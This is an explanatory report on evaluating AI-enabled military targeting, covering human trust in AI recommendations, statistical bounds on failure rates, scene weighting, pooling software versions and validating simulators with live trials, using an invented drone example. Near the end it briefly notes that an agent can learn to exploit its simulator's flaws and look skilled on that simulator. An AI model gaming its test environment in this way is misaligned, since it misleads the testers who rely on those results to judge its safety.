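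*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports experiments in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study, but points out that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence.

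A lower approval rate for AI nominations than for human ones is evidence of aversion if the two sources deserve equal trust, but it doesn't show how many wrong targets the participants would have caught. For example, if operators approved 20% of a machine's wrong nominations and 30% of a human analyst's, they would be averse to the machine compared with the analyst but would still let one in five of its errors through.

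The finding about detail could mean that more information about a target helps operators judge it (a higher d′, in signal detection terms), or only that it makes the recommendation more persuasive (a shifted threshold). To find out which, testers would have to include wrong recommendations with equally detailed explanations and see whether operators approve those more often too. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

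### Labels on a gunner's screen

In an Australian experiment funded by the army's research scheme, the machine made hardly any difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The trainees watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone), and clicked if they chose to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

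A first group of 54 trainees saw clear clips and made the correct decision 77.6% of the time. Since the labels had no significant effect, the researchers suspected that the pictures were too easy, and showed darker, blurred clips to another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect:

| Label | Correct decisions, clear clips | Correct decisions, blurred clips |
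|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The paper reports these percentages for one of its two sets of clips, but they average to the overall accuracy, so they probably cover both sets. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each trainee judged 12 clips, so the margin of error on a difference between two labels is roughly 8 percentage points for clear clips and 12 for blurred ones.

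The object in the person's hands affected the trainees' accuracy far more than the labels did. In one set of clips, swapping a rifle for an oddly shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94% to 32% in clear conditions, and from 87% to 20% in blurred ones. Correct labels should have been most useful in the camera clips, but the statistical model estimated one average effect of labels for rifles and cameras together, so it can't be used to tell whether labels helped with the camera in particular.

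The paper also concludes that trainees hesitated to fire, because accuracy with clear clips was 96.1% when they should have held fire and only 68.9% when they should have shot. But about half the clips showed a weapon, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%, not the reported 77.6%. The numbers make more sense if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, trainees shot nearly everyone who was armed and about two in five of those who were not. This would be like confusing the 4% of correct nominations that the drone operator vetoes with the 49% of vetoes that are mistaken.

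Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake, and some said they felt no urgency, which may explain why they ignored the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that the briefing had warned trainees about wrong labels, and that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Still, in 45.2% of responses about wrong labels on blurred clips, trainees said the label had affected their decision for the worse. Either the trainees misjudged their own behaviour or the effects on different people cancelled out.

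### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, Kahn and colleagues counted changes to a wrong answer, *Black Box Warfare* compared trust in machines with trust in people, and the Australian study compared accuracy with and without labels. The same person could rarely change an answer, trust human analysts more than AI, and still approve too many wrong nominations.

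The task matters because people rely on advice when they can't judge for themselves. A civilian with ten seconds to compare wing shapes has little besides the advice to rely on, whereas a trainee can see someone raise a rifle. Within the survey, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Higher stakes may make people more likely to veto. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to trust the AI when many civilians might die. This fits signal detection theory, under which people should be more cautious when a wrong strike would do more harm. The theory doesn't explain why they were less cautious with human sources, unless they thought those sources were more accurate or that it would be easier to share the blame with a person.

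Time pressure probably has the opposite effect, because a hurried operator may accept more nominations without checking them. None of the four studies varied queue length, so they cannot show how much of the rise in missed corrections under load comes from operators trusting the machine more and how much comes from operators not looking at the nominations.

Feedback may explain why the Australian trainees ignored their labels while people in the aircraft survey followed some of the advice. The trainees could often see that a label was wrong. The survey gave feedback only in the practice rounds, before any advice appeared, so participants had little chance to learn how bad the advice was. In both experiments about half of the machine's advice was wrong, which is no better than chance, so ignoring it was good judgement and it would be unfair to call it aversion.

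A fielded machine would be right far more often than the aids in these experiments, so operators might trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how many of a machine's errors operators miss when it is wrong once in a hundred nominations.

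### From surveys to moving weapons

In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice, but the drone operator sees the nomination first and may never form an independent opinion. The label "rocket launcher" can draw the operator's attention to whatever in the picture looks like a launcher. Testers could measure this effect by having one group of operators classify each image before the label appears and another group classify it afterwards, then comparing the two groups' sensitivity (d′).

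Doing nothing also has different effects. Survey respondents who kept their answer when the machine disagreed were rejecting its advice, but an operator who does nothing while supervising drones that fire unless stopped accepts the machine's choice. The same reluctance to act would look like algorithm aversion in the survey and automation bias on the battlefield, so respondents' low rate of switching to the machine's answer is no reason to expect operators to catch a high share of its errors.

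The tasks were also too short for people to get bored, or to build up trust over hundreds of correct nominations before an error appeared. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, and the Australian session lasted about 20. Participants made one decision at a time and had no aircraft to keep apart.

When a weapon is moving, the right decision can also change after the operator has made it. An operator who judges still pictures well may be slow to withdraw an approval. A trial of the drones should therefore include errors that appear after approval, and record whether the operator notices them in time to call off the attack.

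## Estimating a failure rate from simulated trials

The invented log records 12 wrong strikes in 1,200 nominations, an observed failure rate of 1%. Another 1,200 nominations under the same conditions could easily produce 8 wrong strikes or 17, so testers need a range of failure rates that fit the count. The width of that range depends on the number of trials and how much the trials have in common.

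### The binomial model

The simplest model assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that no trial affects another. The chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* trials is then

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

Testers know *k* and *n* and want *p*, so they use the formula in reverse. To find the upper limit, they raise *p* until a count of *k* or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. To find the lower limit, they lower *p* until a count of *k* or more would be equally rare. For 12 wrong strikes in 1,200 nominations, this 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Testers who only want to know how high the failure rate could be use 5% instead of 2.5% for the upper limit, which gives a bound of 1.6%.

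The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole series many times, at least 95% of their upper bounds would lie above the true failure rate. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of failing less than 1.6% of the time, because that probability also depends on how likely each possible rate was before the trials.

A failure rate estimated from few trials has a very wide margin of error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, warns that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials each may differ only by chance. The difference is two successes, or 10 percentage points, and its margin of error is almost 30 points.

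### When nothing fails

With no failures, the formula becomes (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

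To demonstrate 99% reliability with 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure. A system that fails 1% of the time would have just over a 5% chance of passing 298 trials in a row (0.99^298) and just under a 5% chance of passing 299. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability requires 2,995 flawless trials, and 99.99% requires 29,956, which would take 166 hours at three nominations a minute.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. Testers can allow a few failures if they run more trials:

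| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate of 1% or less | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

Even a system with a tenth of the maximum allowed failure rate would fail the shortest test about one time in four. It would be much less likely to fail the 773-trial test.

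Testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials but see one failure, so they continue to 473. After a second failure they continue to 628 (the number needed when two failures are allowed), and after a third they continue to 773 and stop. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would have about an 11% chance of passing at one of these four points, more than twice the 5% the testers meant to allow. Sequential tests adjust the limits each time testers check the results, so they can stop early without this extra risk. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robot control programs, which needed up to 32% fewer trials than competing tests at equal accuracy.

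*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying upper bounds also gives a result that is too pessimistic. Suppose the drones make no errors in 300 nominations, and operators catch all of 60 seeded errors in a separate trial. The rule of three gives upper bounds of 1% for the machine error rate and 5% for the share of errors that operators miss, and their product is 0.05%. But if both rates were that high, the chance of seeing no failure in either trial would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, well below the 5% that a 95% bound allows. A 95% bound on the product, calculated from both trials together, is about 0.0125%. Neither figure accounts for the tendency of machine and operator to fail on the same scenes, which raises the true rate.

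### Many decisions by few operators

Decisions by the same operator tend to resemble each other, because some people are careful and others are not. Suppose 20 operators make 50 decisions each without a failure. A tester who treats these as 1,000 independent trials gets an upper bound of 0.3%. To allow for the resemblance, statisticians divide the number of trials by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ,

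where *b* is the number of decisions per operator and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same operator. A correlation of 0 means that one decision gives no information about that operator's others, and 1 means that an operator gets either everything right or everything wrong. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 1,000 decisions are then worth about 169 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.8%.

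| Within-operator correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound (rule of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 671 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 15% |

The design effect is a rule about variance, so applying it to a series without failures is a conservative approximation. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound is highest, at about 1.6%, when a minority of operators fail often and the rest never fail. If failure rates instead vary smoothly between operators, following the commonly used beta distribution, the bound is about 0.9%. All these figures are well above 0.3%.

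When a series of trials has no failures, every operator has the same record, so testers cannot see how much operators differ. They have to estimate the correlation from other data, such as earlier trials that did contain failures, trials with harder scenes or trials of a similar weapon. A correlation estimated from harder scenes may not apply to easy ones, so it is sensible to report the bound for several values of the correlation.

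When some trials fail, testers can measure the effect of clustering directly. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) adapts a standard method for this to measures of prediction accuracy. The method compares each operator's failures with the number expected from the overall rate, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose the 20 operators had ten failures in 1,000 trials, five each by two people. The overall rate is 1%, so each operator would be expected to have half a failure, and the squared differences add up to 45. The standard error is √45/1,000, or 0.67 percentage points, while the formula for independent trials gives only 0.31. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored clustering also underestimated the uncertainty.

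Their method relies on an approximation that needs many clusters, and twenty operators are too few. It also excludes rates of exactly 0% or 100%. For a series with no failures, it would give a standard error of zero, as if the testers had proved that the system never fails. Even in the example with ten failures, the usual 95% interval would be 1% ± 1.3%, which extends below zero.

Recruiting more operators lowers the bound more than having each one make more decisions. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 operators making ten decisions each would give a design effect of 1.9 and a bound of about 0.6%. With only 20 operators and the same correlation, the effective sample cannot exceed 200, however many decisions they make, so the bound cannot fall below 1.5%. New operators need training, though, and an army may have few to spare.

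Clustering can also come from sources other than people. *Physical AI* lists shared equipment and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated. A constructive simulation with no randomness gives the same result every time it runs a scene, so 1,000 runs of that scene count as a single trial.

Trials may not be independent if the machine remembers earlier missions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. An early mistake can affect every later step, and retained memory can carry it into the next run. The average failure rate may still be usable, but the calculated uncertainty will be too small. Testers can reset the memory between trials, which makes the trials more independent but less like continuous use in the field.

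### Separating operators from scenes

If all 20 operators judge the same 50 images, one misleading image could fool most of them. The failures then cluster by image as well as by operator. A mixed model handles both by extending the logistic regression used for operator load:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + operator effect + scene effect.

Here *p* is the chance that a particular operator fails on a particular scene. The model treats the operators and scenes in the trial as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. Testers can add terms for load, weather or software version.

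*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies such models to tests of 22 language models. It distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the drones, these correspond to the failure rate on these 50 scenes and the failure rate on scenes like them. An army usually wants to know the rate on similar scenes, which is more uncertain. Showing the same 50 images repeatedly can make the estimate for those images very precise, but it gives little information about other images.

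The model also shows whether the same images consistently cause failures. For a given kind of scene, a 10% failure rate could mean that one image in ten fools every operator, or that every image fools one operator in ten. In the first case, the manufacturer should study the misleading images. In the second, operators may need more time or training. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, describes a similar contrast between two sets of questions on which language models scored about 83%.

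The summary also reports that human difficulty labels were only weakly related to what was difficult for the language models. Drone testers should therefore be wary of using experts' judgments of which scenes are "hard" in place of measured failure rates.

Mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions. Their output is also easy to misread, because the failure rate of a typical operator differs from the average across all operators. Suppose a typical operator fails 1% of the time and operators' log-odds of failure vary with a standard deviation of 1. The average failure rate, which is the figure a commander needs, is then about 1.6%, because the worst operators raise the average more than the best ones lower it.

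### Choosing the scenes

None of these calculations helps if testers leave out the scenes in which the system fails. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic steps of test design as choosing the system's tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that allow conclusions across those conditions. According to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, the Pentagon requires test plans to explain how statistical tools will cover the chosen factors and conditions.

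A factorial design tries every combination of the chosen conditions. Suppose the drones fail on 1% of nominations in clear weather, 2% in rain and 3% when targets are under netting, but on 20% when there is both rain and netting. Testers who changed one condition at a time would miss the 20% failure rate. The disadvantage of a factorial design is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Six conditions with three settings each, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain, give 3^6, or 729, combinations, and testers would learn little from one trial of each about how often the drones fail in any one combination.

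Combinatorial designs reduce the number of runs by covering only small groups of conditions. With six conditions at three settings each, 18 runs can include every pair of settings. These runs would include rain with netting, but could miss a failure that needs rain, netting and a weak video link together. Covering every set of three settings takes more runs.

All such designs assume that a few test points represent the situations around them. Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot assume this about a machine whose workings they cannot see. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that some AI models are sensitive to small changes in their input. A drone that recognises a launcher in light and heavy rain might still miss it in moderate rain.

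Sorting situations into classes and testing one from each can fail too. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI agent that proposes moving two units. One move takes a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might sample the harmless one and conclude that the class is safe. The review is mostly theoretical and reports no experiments, but the same problem arises with the drones, where "truck nominated near buildings" includes both a truck near an empty shed and a truck near a school.

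Testers can also vary scenarios at random, without dividing them into classes. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends software that changes the weather, terrain, sensor noise and positions of objects, which can produce cases that no tester would have thought of. Department of Defense guidance also warns that poorly chosen ranges can bias the results. If the software picks every level of rain equally often, the measured failure rate applies to a world in which storms are as common as dry days.

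*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) combines random variation with designed experiments. It turns a written scenario, such as a drone searching for a mobile radar, into thousands of simulated versions with different weather, GPS quality and numbers of bystanders. Each version gets a difficulty score from 0 to 100. A run is treated as only as difficult as its easiest factor, so success in thick fog at midday does not count as evidence that the drone can handle fog at dusk.

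The scores are not failure rates, and failing a check can raise a drone's score. In an example from the paper, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 in its first run, and scores 30, the lowest of the three. In the second run it fails the easiest check, which is then left out of the calculation, so it scores 50. Its average is 40, whereas a drone that passed every check would have scored 30, so a buyer who looked only at the scores would prefer the worse drone. The paper also reports a "confidence" of 83%, but this is the share of checks passed, not a measure of statistical uncertainty.

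### Weighting scenes by how common they are

Testers often run equal numbers of trials in each kind of scene, which gives them good information about rare conditions but a misleading average. In this invented case, the failure rate per nomination depends strongly on the scene:

| Scene | Failure rate | Share of trials | Expected share in service | Contribution to the service rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
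| Routine | 0.5% | one third | 90% | 0.45% |
| Jammed | 4% | one third | 8% | 0.32% |
| Decoy | 30% | one third | 2% | 0.60% |
| All | | 11.5% | | 1.37% |

The last row gives the average failure rate under each mix. The average is 11.5% with equal numbers of trials per scenario, but 1.37% under the expected scenario mix. Both figures come from the same trials, and neither applies to a war with a different mix. Under the expected mix, decoys make up only 2% of scenes but cause 44% of failures, so a fix for decoys could reduce failures more than an improvement in routine scenes.

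The weights also affect how many trials each kind of scene needs. With 1,000 trials of each, the margin of error on the 1.37% is about 0.4 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from routine scenes, because their failure rate, though low, has a weight of 90%. If testers gave about 72% of the 3,000 trials to routine scenes, 18% to jammed ones and 10% to decoys, the margin would fall to about 0.3 points, but they would learn less about decoy scenes.

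Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate for each kind of scene stays the same when the mix of scenes changes. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that handles each image separately, but not for an operator, who may catch more decoys when they are common, as with seeded errors. Test teams can run unusual mixes in simulations of the machine alone and keep the mix in the operator's sessions close to the expected one.

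### Searching for failures

Software can search for rare failures by running the simulation, recording which conditions bring the drone close to a mistake, and trying more conditions like them. The autonomous-systems guidebook recommends searching in particular for boundaries, where a small change in conditions has a large effect on the machine's behaviour. For example, if a drone recognises a launcher reliably from up to 1.8 km and almost never from beyond 2 km, trials at 1.9 km are more informative than trials at 500 m.

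The guidebook applies the same idea to the test budget. Testers start with large batches of cheap simulations and save accurate, expensive tests for the conditions where they expect to learn most. They skip cases in which the AI will obviously fail or easily succeed. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but leaving out the easy successes, which make up most of ordinary use, can make the measured failure rate far too high. Leaving out the obvious failures lowers it.

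To get a rate from a search, testers have to give each trial a weight:

weight = chance of the scene in service / chance of the scene in the search.

Suppose a search spends 40% of its 1,000 trials on decoys, 20% on jammed scenes and 40% on routine ones, with the same failure rates as before:

| Scene | Trials | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 400 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
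| Jammed | 200 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Decoy | 400 | 120 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | | 13.7 |

The raw failure rate is 13%, but the weighted rate is 13.7/1,000, or 1.37% again. The calculation works here because testers know how often the search chose each kind of scene, and the search chose scenes at random within each kind. A search that also looked for the most convincing decoys would need a separate weight for each decoy. Many search programs move towards whatever caused the last failure and do not record the probability of choosing each scene. Testers cannot reweight these programs' results, so they should treat them as a list of faults and estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample.

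Weighted estimates can also be unstable. Each routine failure in this example counts 45 times as much as a decoy failure. There were only two routine failures, and one more or one fewer would change the estimated rate by 0.225 percentage points. Scenes that the search never covers get no weight, however common they are in service.

### Pooling old and new software versions

By the time testers have run enough trials, the manufacturer may have updated the software. Discarding all the old trials wastes weeks of operators' time, but if testers keep them, they are assuming that the update didn't affect the failure rate. The Department of Defense lists rapid changes to AI systems among the reasons testers can't easily generalise from particular tests.

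Pooling trials from different versions of a system is easiest to defend when the changes between versions cannot affect the decision that testers are measuring. A new map colour on the maintenance screen probably has no effect on target recognition, but a retrained recognition model could change every target nomination, even if the manufacturer only meant to fix its performance in snow.

Testers can check how much an update changed the system's errors by replaying saved sensor images through both versions. Suppose the old version makes 12 errors on 1,000 images and the new one makes 10. If the new version fixed three old errors and added one, the two versions behave almost identically. But if it fixed all 12 and made ten new ones, they have no errors in common. Operators might find the new errors much easier or harder to spot, so testers could not reuse the old catch rate even though the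 machine error rate had barely changed.

"No significant difference" is not enough to justify pooling. If two versions each fail on 3 of 300 nominations, the observed difference is zero, but its margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. The new version could be failing more than twice as often as the old one. Hong and colleagues recommend a noninferiority test, in which testers choose the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate in advance and accept the new version only if the data rule out a larger increase. With a limit of half a percentage point, 300 trials per version would be far too few.

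Operators may also veto less often once the machine improves. Testers therefore need new data on operator behavior after an update, even if they can pool machine-error data from before and after it for scenes the update didn't affect.

Some systems change without an update. Richard and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tracks ships at sea and passes its own inferences from one watch to the next. After a month, its memory differs from the one testers examined, although the software version is the same. Rules that require new tests only after a declared change would not catch this, so the review recommends setting an expiry date on test evidence.

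### Using earlier evidence as a prior

Bayesian statistics offers a middle way between discarding old trials and counting them in full. Testers describe what they believed about the failure rate before the new trials, called the prior, and update it with the new data. A convenient prior acts like *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes. After *k* failures in *n* new trials, the average estimate is

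(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Suppose the old version of a system failed in 10 of 1,000 trials and the new version failed in none of 100. If testers think each old trial is worth a fifth of a new one, they count the old trials as 2 failures in 200, and the estimated failure rate is 2/300, or about 0.7%. Counting the old trials in full would give 10/1,100, or about 0.9%. With only the new trials, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3%.

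The weight of one fifth is a judgement, and giving the old trials too much weight can hide a serious fault. If the old version had no failures in 2,000 trials and the new one had 3 in 100, full pooling gives an estimated failure rate of 0.14%, although the new version failed in 3% of its own trials. Testers should set the weight before they see the new results, show how the estimate changes with other weights, and reduce the weight if the old and new data clearly disagree.

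A prior meant to be neutral can also affect the estimate, especially when nothing fails. After 299 flawless trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) points out such conflicts and argues for using real prior information instead. It also concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that deliberately cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later.

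A buyer choosing between two drones should compare the full range of plausible failure rates for both. Suppose the current drone has failed in 10 of 1,000 trials, and a new one in none of 100. Comparing the current drone's observed rate of 1% with the new drone's upper bound of 3% would lead the buyer to keep the current one, but it treats the new drone's worst plausible rate as its likely rate. After comparing the ranges, the buyer might decide to pay for more trials of the new drone.

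### Reliability growth curves

When engineers fix faults throughout a test programme, no two months of trials measure quite the same system. A reliability growth curve uses the trend instead. In a common version, the total number of failures after *t* trials is

*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β,

where λ sets the scale. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. The drones would have 16 failures in the first 400 nominations, 32 in the first 1,600 and 64 in the first 6,400. The overall rate after 6,400 nominations is 1%, but it counts failures from faults that engineers have since fixed. The current rate is the slope of the curve, which is 0.5%. To reach 0.1% at the same pace of improvement, the programme would need 160,000 nominations, so a manager could see early that more testing alone would not meet that target.

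More detailed models separate the faults that engineers plan to fix from those they will leave. The software reliability handbook from CSIAC (2013), an information centre sponsored by the Pentagon, lists the quantities such a projection needs, including the average effectiveness of fixes and the rate at which new faults appear. Suppose the drones fail on 1% of nominations, with 0.2 percentage points from faults that engineers will leave and 0.8 from faults they would fix, and that a fix removes 70% of a fault's failures on average. Even if engineers found and fixed every fault in the second group, the rate would fall only to 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.8%, or 0.44%, a limit they call the growth potential. If faults causing 0.1 points of that group's 0.8 have not yet been found, the rate after the current fixes would be 0.51%.

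The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using growth curves to track major failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions, and to predict when a system will be good enough. It warns that testers may choose the wrong model, estimate its parameters badly or violate its assumptions. It also warns that most models ignore changes in the environment and that simple models may not suit complex systems.

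With the drones, a change in test conditions could easily look like progress. If testers move from decoys to routine scenes, the failure rate will fall even if nobody improves the software. Moving from clear weather to jamming could hide a real improvement. Testers can avoid both problems by using the same mix of scenario types at every stage, but they need new scenes each time so that neither the manufacturer nor the operators learn the answers.

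Removing faults one at a time also works poorly with machine learning. Engineers who retrain a model to recognise farm trucks may make it worse at recognising launchers, so a later version can bring back old failures. Operators also improve with practice, and testers can't tell from a curve of joint failures how much of the improvement came from the operators and how much from the machine. To estimate the failure rate of the version that soldiers will receive, testers should freeze the software and run new trials with operators who have had only the normal training. If they want to demonstrate 99% reliability with no failures allowed, they need 299 independent trials of that version, even if the growth curve was smooth.

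## Testing whether simulation results hold in live trials

A series of 299 flawless trials demonstrates 99% reliability only under the conditions tested. If testers used a simulator, the weapon could still fail far more often outdoors, where radio links drop out, lenses get dusty and vehicles block each other. Testers therefore repeat some trials live and compare the results, although they can afford only a few.

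### Three causes of mismatch

A simulated failure rate can differ from the live one for three reasons, each with its own remedy:

| Cause | Example with the drones | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario mix changes | The enemy uses more decoys than testers expected | Reweight the rates already measured |
| The failure rate within a kind of scene changes | Real jamming damages the video more than simulated jamming does | Correct the simulator and run new trials of that scene |
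| A situation arises that nobody simulated | Heat shuts down the operator's computer | Add the situation to the simulator and test it |

The three invented scene types from the previous section show how much the mix alone can matter. Suppose testers expected 90% routine scenes, 8% jammed ones and 2% with decoys, but in heavy fighting the shares turn out to be 40%, 40% and 20%:

| Scene | Failure rate | Contribution with the expected mix | Contribution in heavy fighting |
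|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.2% |
| Jammed | 4% | 0.32% | 1.6% |
| Decoy | 30% | 0.60% | 6.0% |
| All | | 1.37% | 7.8% |

Failures rise from 1.37% to 7.8% of nominations, almost six times as many, although neither the drones nor the operator got worse at any kind of scene. Testers can repeat this calculation for any mix of scenes without running another trial, as long as the operator's catch rate in each kind of scene stays the same.

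Reweighting does not help if one of the three rates is wrong. Suppose the drones fail in 12% of jammed scenes on the range, rather than the 4% found in simulation. The overall failure rate would then be 2.0% with the expected mix and 11% in heavy fighting. The simulator would have understated the rate by 0.6 percentage points in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so it may be accurate enough for planning patrols but not for planning an assault.

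Testers have no failure rate to reweight for situations that nobody simulated, so they can only set limits on the overall rate. If 3% of nominations come from such situations, the overall rate with the expected mix is between 1.3%, if the system never fails in them, and 4.3%, if it always does.

Live trials give some idea of how large that share is. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as

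number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

If 200 live nominations include six kinds of situation that came up only once, about 3% of further nominations should be of kinds not yet seen. This estimate depends on how finely testers divide situations into kinds, and it applies to the same range in the same season. An enemy trying to surprise the drones would produce more new kinds of situation.

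A live trial can produce more failures than expected because its mix of scenes differs from the simulation's or because the simulation is inaccurate. Suppose a trial has 120 routine nominations, 60 jammed ones and 20 with decoys. A tester who applied the 1.37% rate to all 200 would expect about three failures. If nine occurred, the simulator would still be right, because its rates for each type of scene predict 0.6 routine, 2.4 jammed and 6 decoy failures, which add up to nine. Only the mix would differ. If there were 18 failures and 11 came from jammed scenes, where only 2.4 were expected, the simulation of jamming would probably be at fault.

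### Validating a simulator

The Pentagon divides simulation checks into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation checks that its results are close enough to reality. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulator for a stated purpose. A simulator can therefore be good enough for training operators but not for estimating how often they fail.

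Testers first write down what they want to use the simulator for and how large an error they could tolerate. For the drones, they might accept errors of 100 metres in detection range and two seconds in response time. If they choose these limits after seeing the results, they can set them loosely enough for almost any simulator to pass.

Testers then run the live trials and rebuild each one in the simulator, using the weather, vehicle positions and radio conditions that actually occurred, since these may differ from the plan. Simulated runs cost little money, so testers can repeat each one many times with different random errors and see where the live result falls among the simulated ones. If the simulator is sound, about one live result in 20 should fall outside the middle 95% of simulated results. If seven of 30 do, the simulator is wrong or its results vary too little.

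Comparing only the final outcomes is not enough, because two errors can cancel out. A simulator might let the drones see too far but make operators respond too slowly, and so arrive at the right failure rate for the wrong reasons. It would then go wrong as soon as testers changed the operator's screen. Testers therefore also compare the quantities that lead up to the outcome, as in these invented results from 30 matched trials:

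| Quantity | Simulator | Live | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which a drone detects a launcher | 1.8 km | 1.5 km | 0.1 km |
| Delay before the nomination reaches the screen | 1.2 s | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Operator's response time | 8.2 s | 8.6 s | 1.5 s |
| Wrong strikes | 0.4 expected | 0 | Too few to compare |

The number of wrong strikes in the live trials is consistent with the simulator's results, but the detection range is not. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second detects a launcher 300 metres later, the operator has 15 seconds less to decide. That delay may be harmless with two drones but do a lot of harm with ten. The response time passes the test because the data rule out a difference of more than two seconds between simulation and live trials.

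If engineers now shorten the simulated detection range to 1.5 km, the simulator will match these 30 trials because it was adjusted to fit them. Testers will then need new live trials to find out whether the correction works elsewhere. It is sensible to set aside some live data for this from the beginning.

Testers also have to use a different simulator from the one that trained the machine. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that the more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match real ones, the more of an agent's learning carries over to a real aircraft. An agent can also learn to exploit its simulator's mistakes, such as an enemy radar that never scans behind itself, and this would look like skill in a test on the same simulator.

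The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that running a simulation faster than real time can make the results less realistic. Some autonomous software makes decisions at a fixed real-time pace, so speeding up the clock gives it less time to make each decision than it would have in flight. The guidebook also warns that relying too much on simulation can lead to surprises in the field, and suggests starting with simple models and adding detail only where it affects the question being tested.

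The last step is to state where the simulator may be used. For the drones, a fair statement might cover detection and radio delay for up to six drones in daylight and light rain, and exclude jamming, night and tired operators. A simulated failure rate from outside those limits could still be right, but no live trial supports it.

### What 30 live trials can show

A few live trials can refute a simulated failure rate much more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose the simulator predicts a rate of 1.37%, and 30 live nominations with the expected mix produce three failures. The 95% interval for the live rate is then about 2% to 27%. If the true rate were 1.37%, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time, so something is wrong with the prediction.

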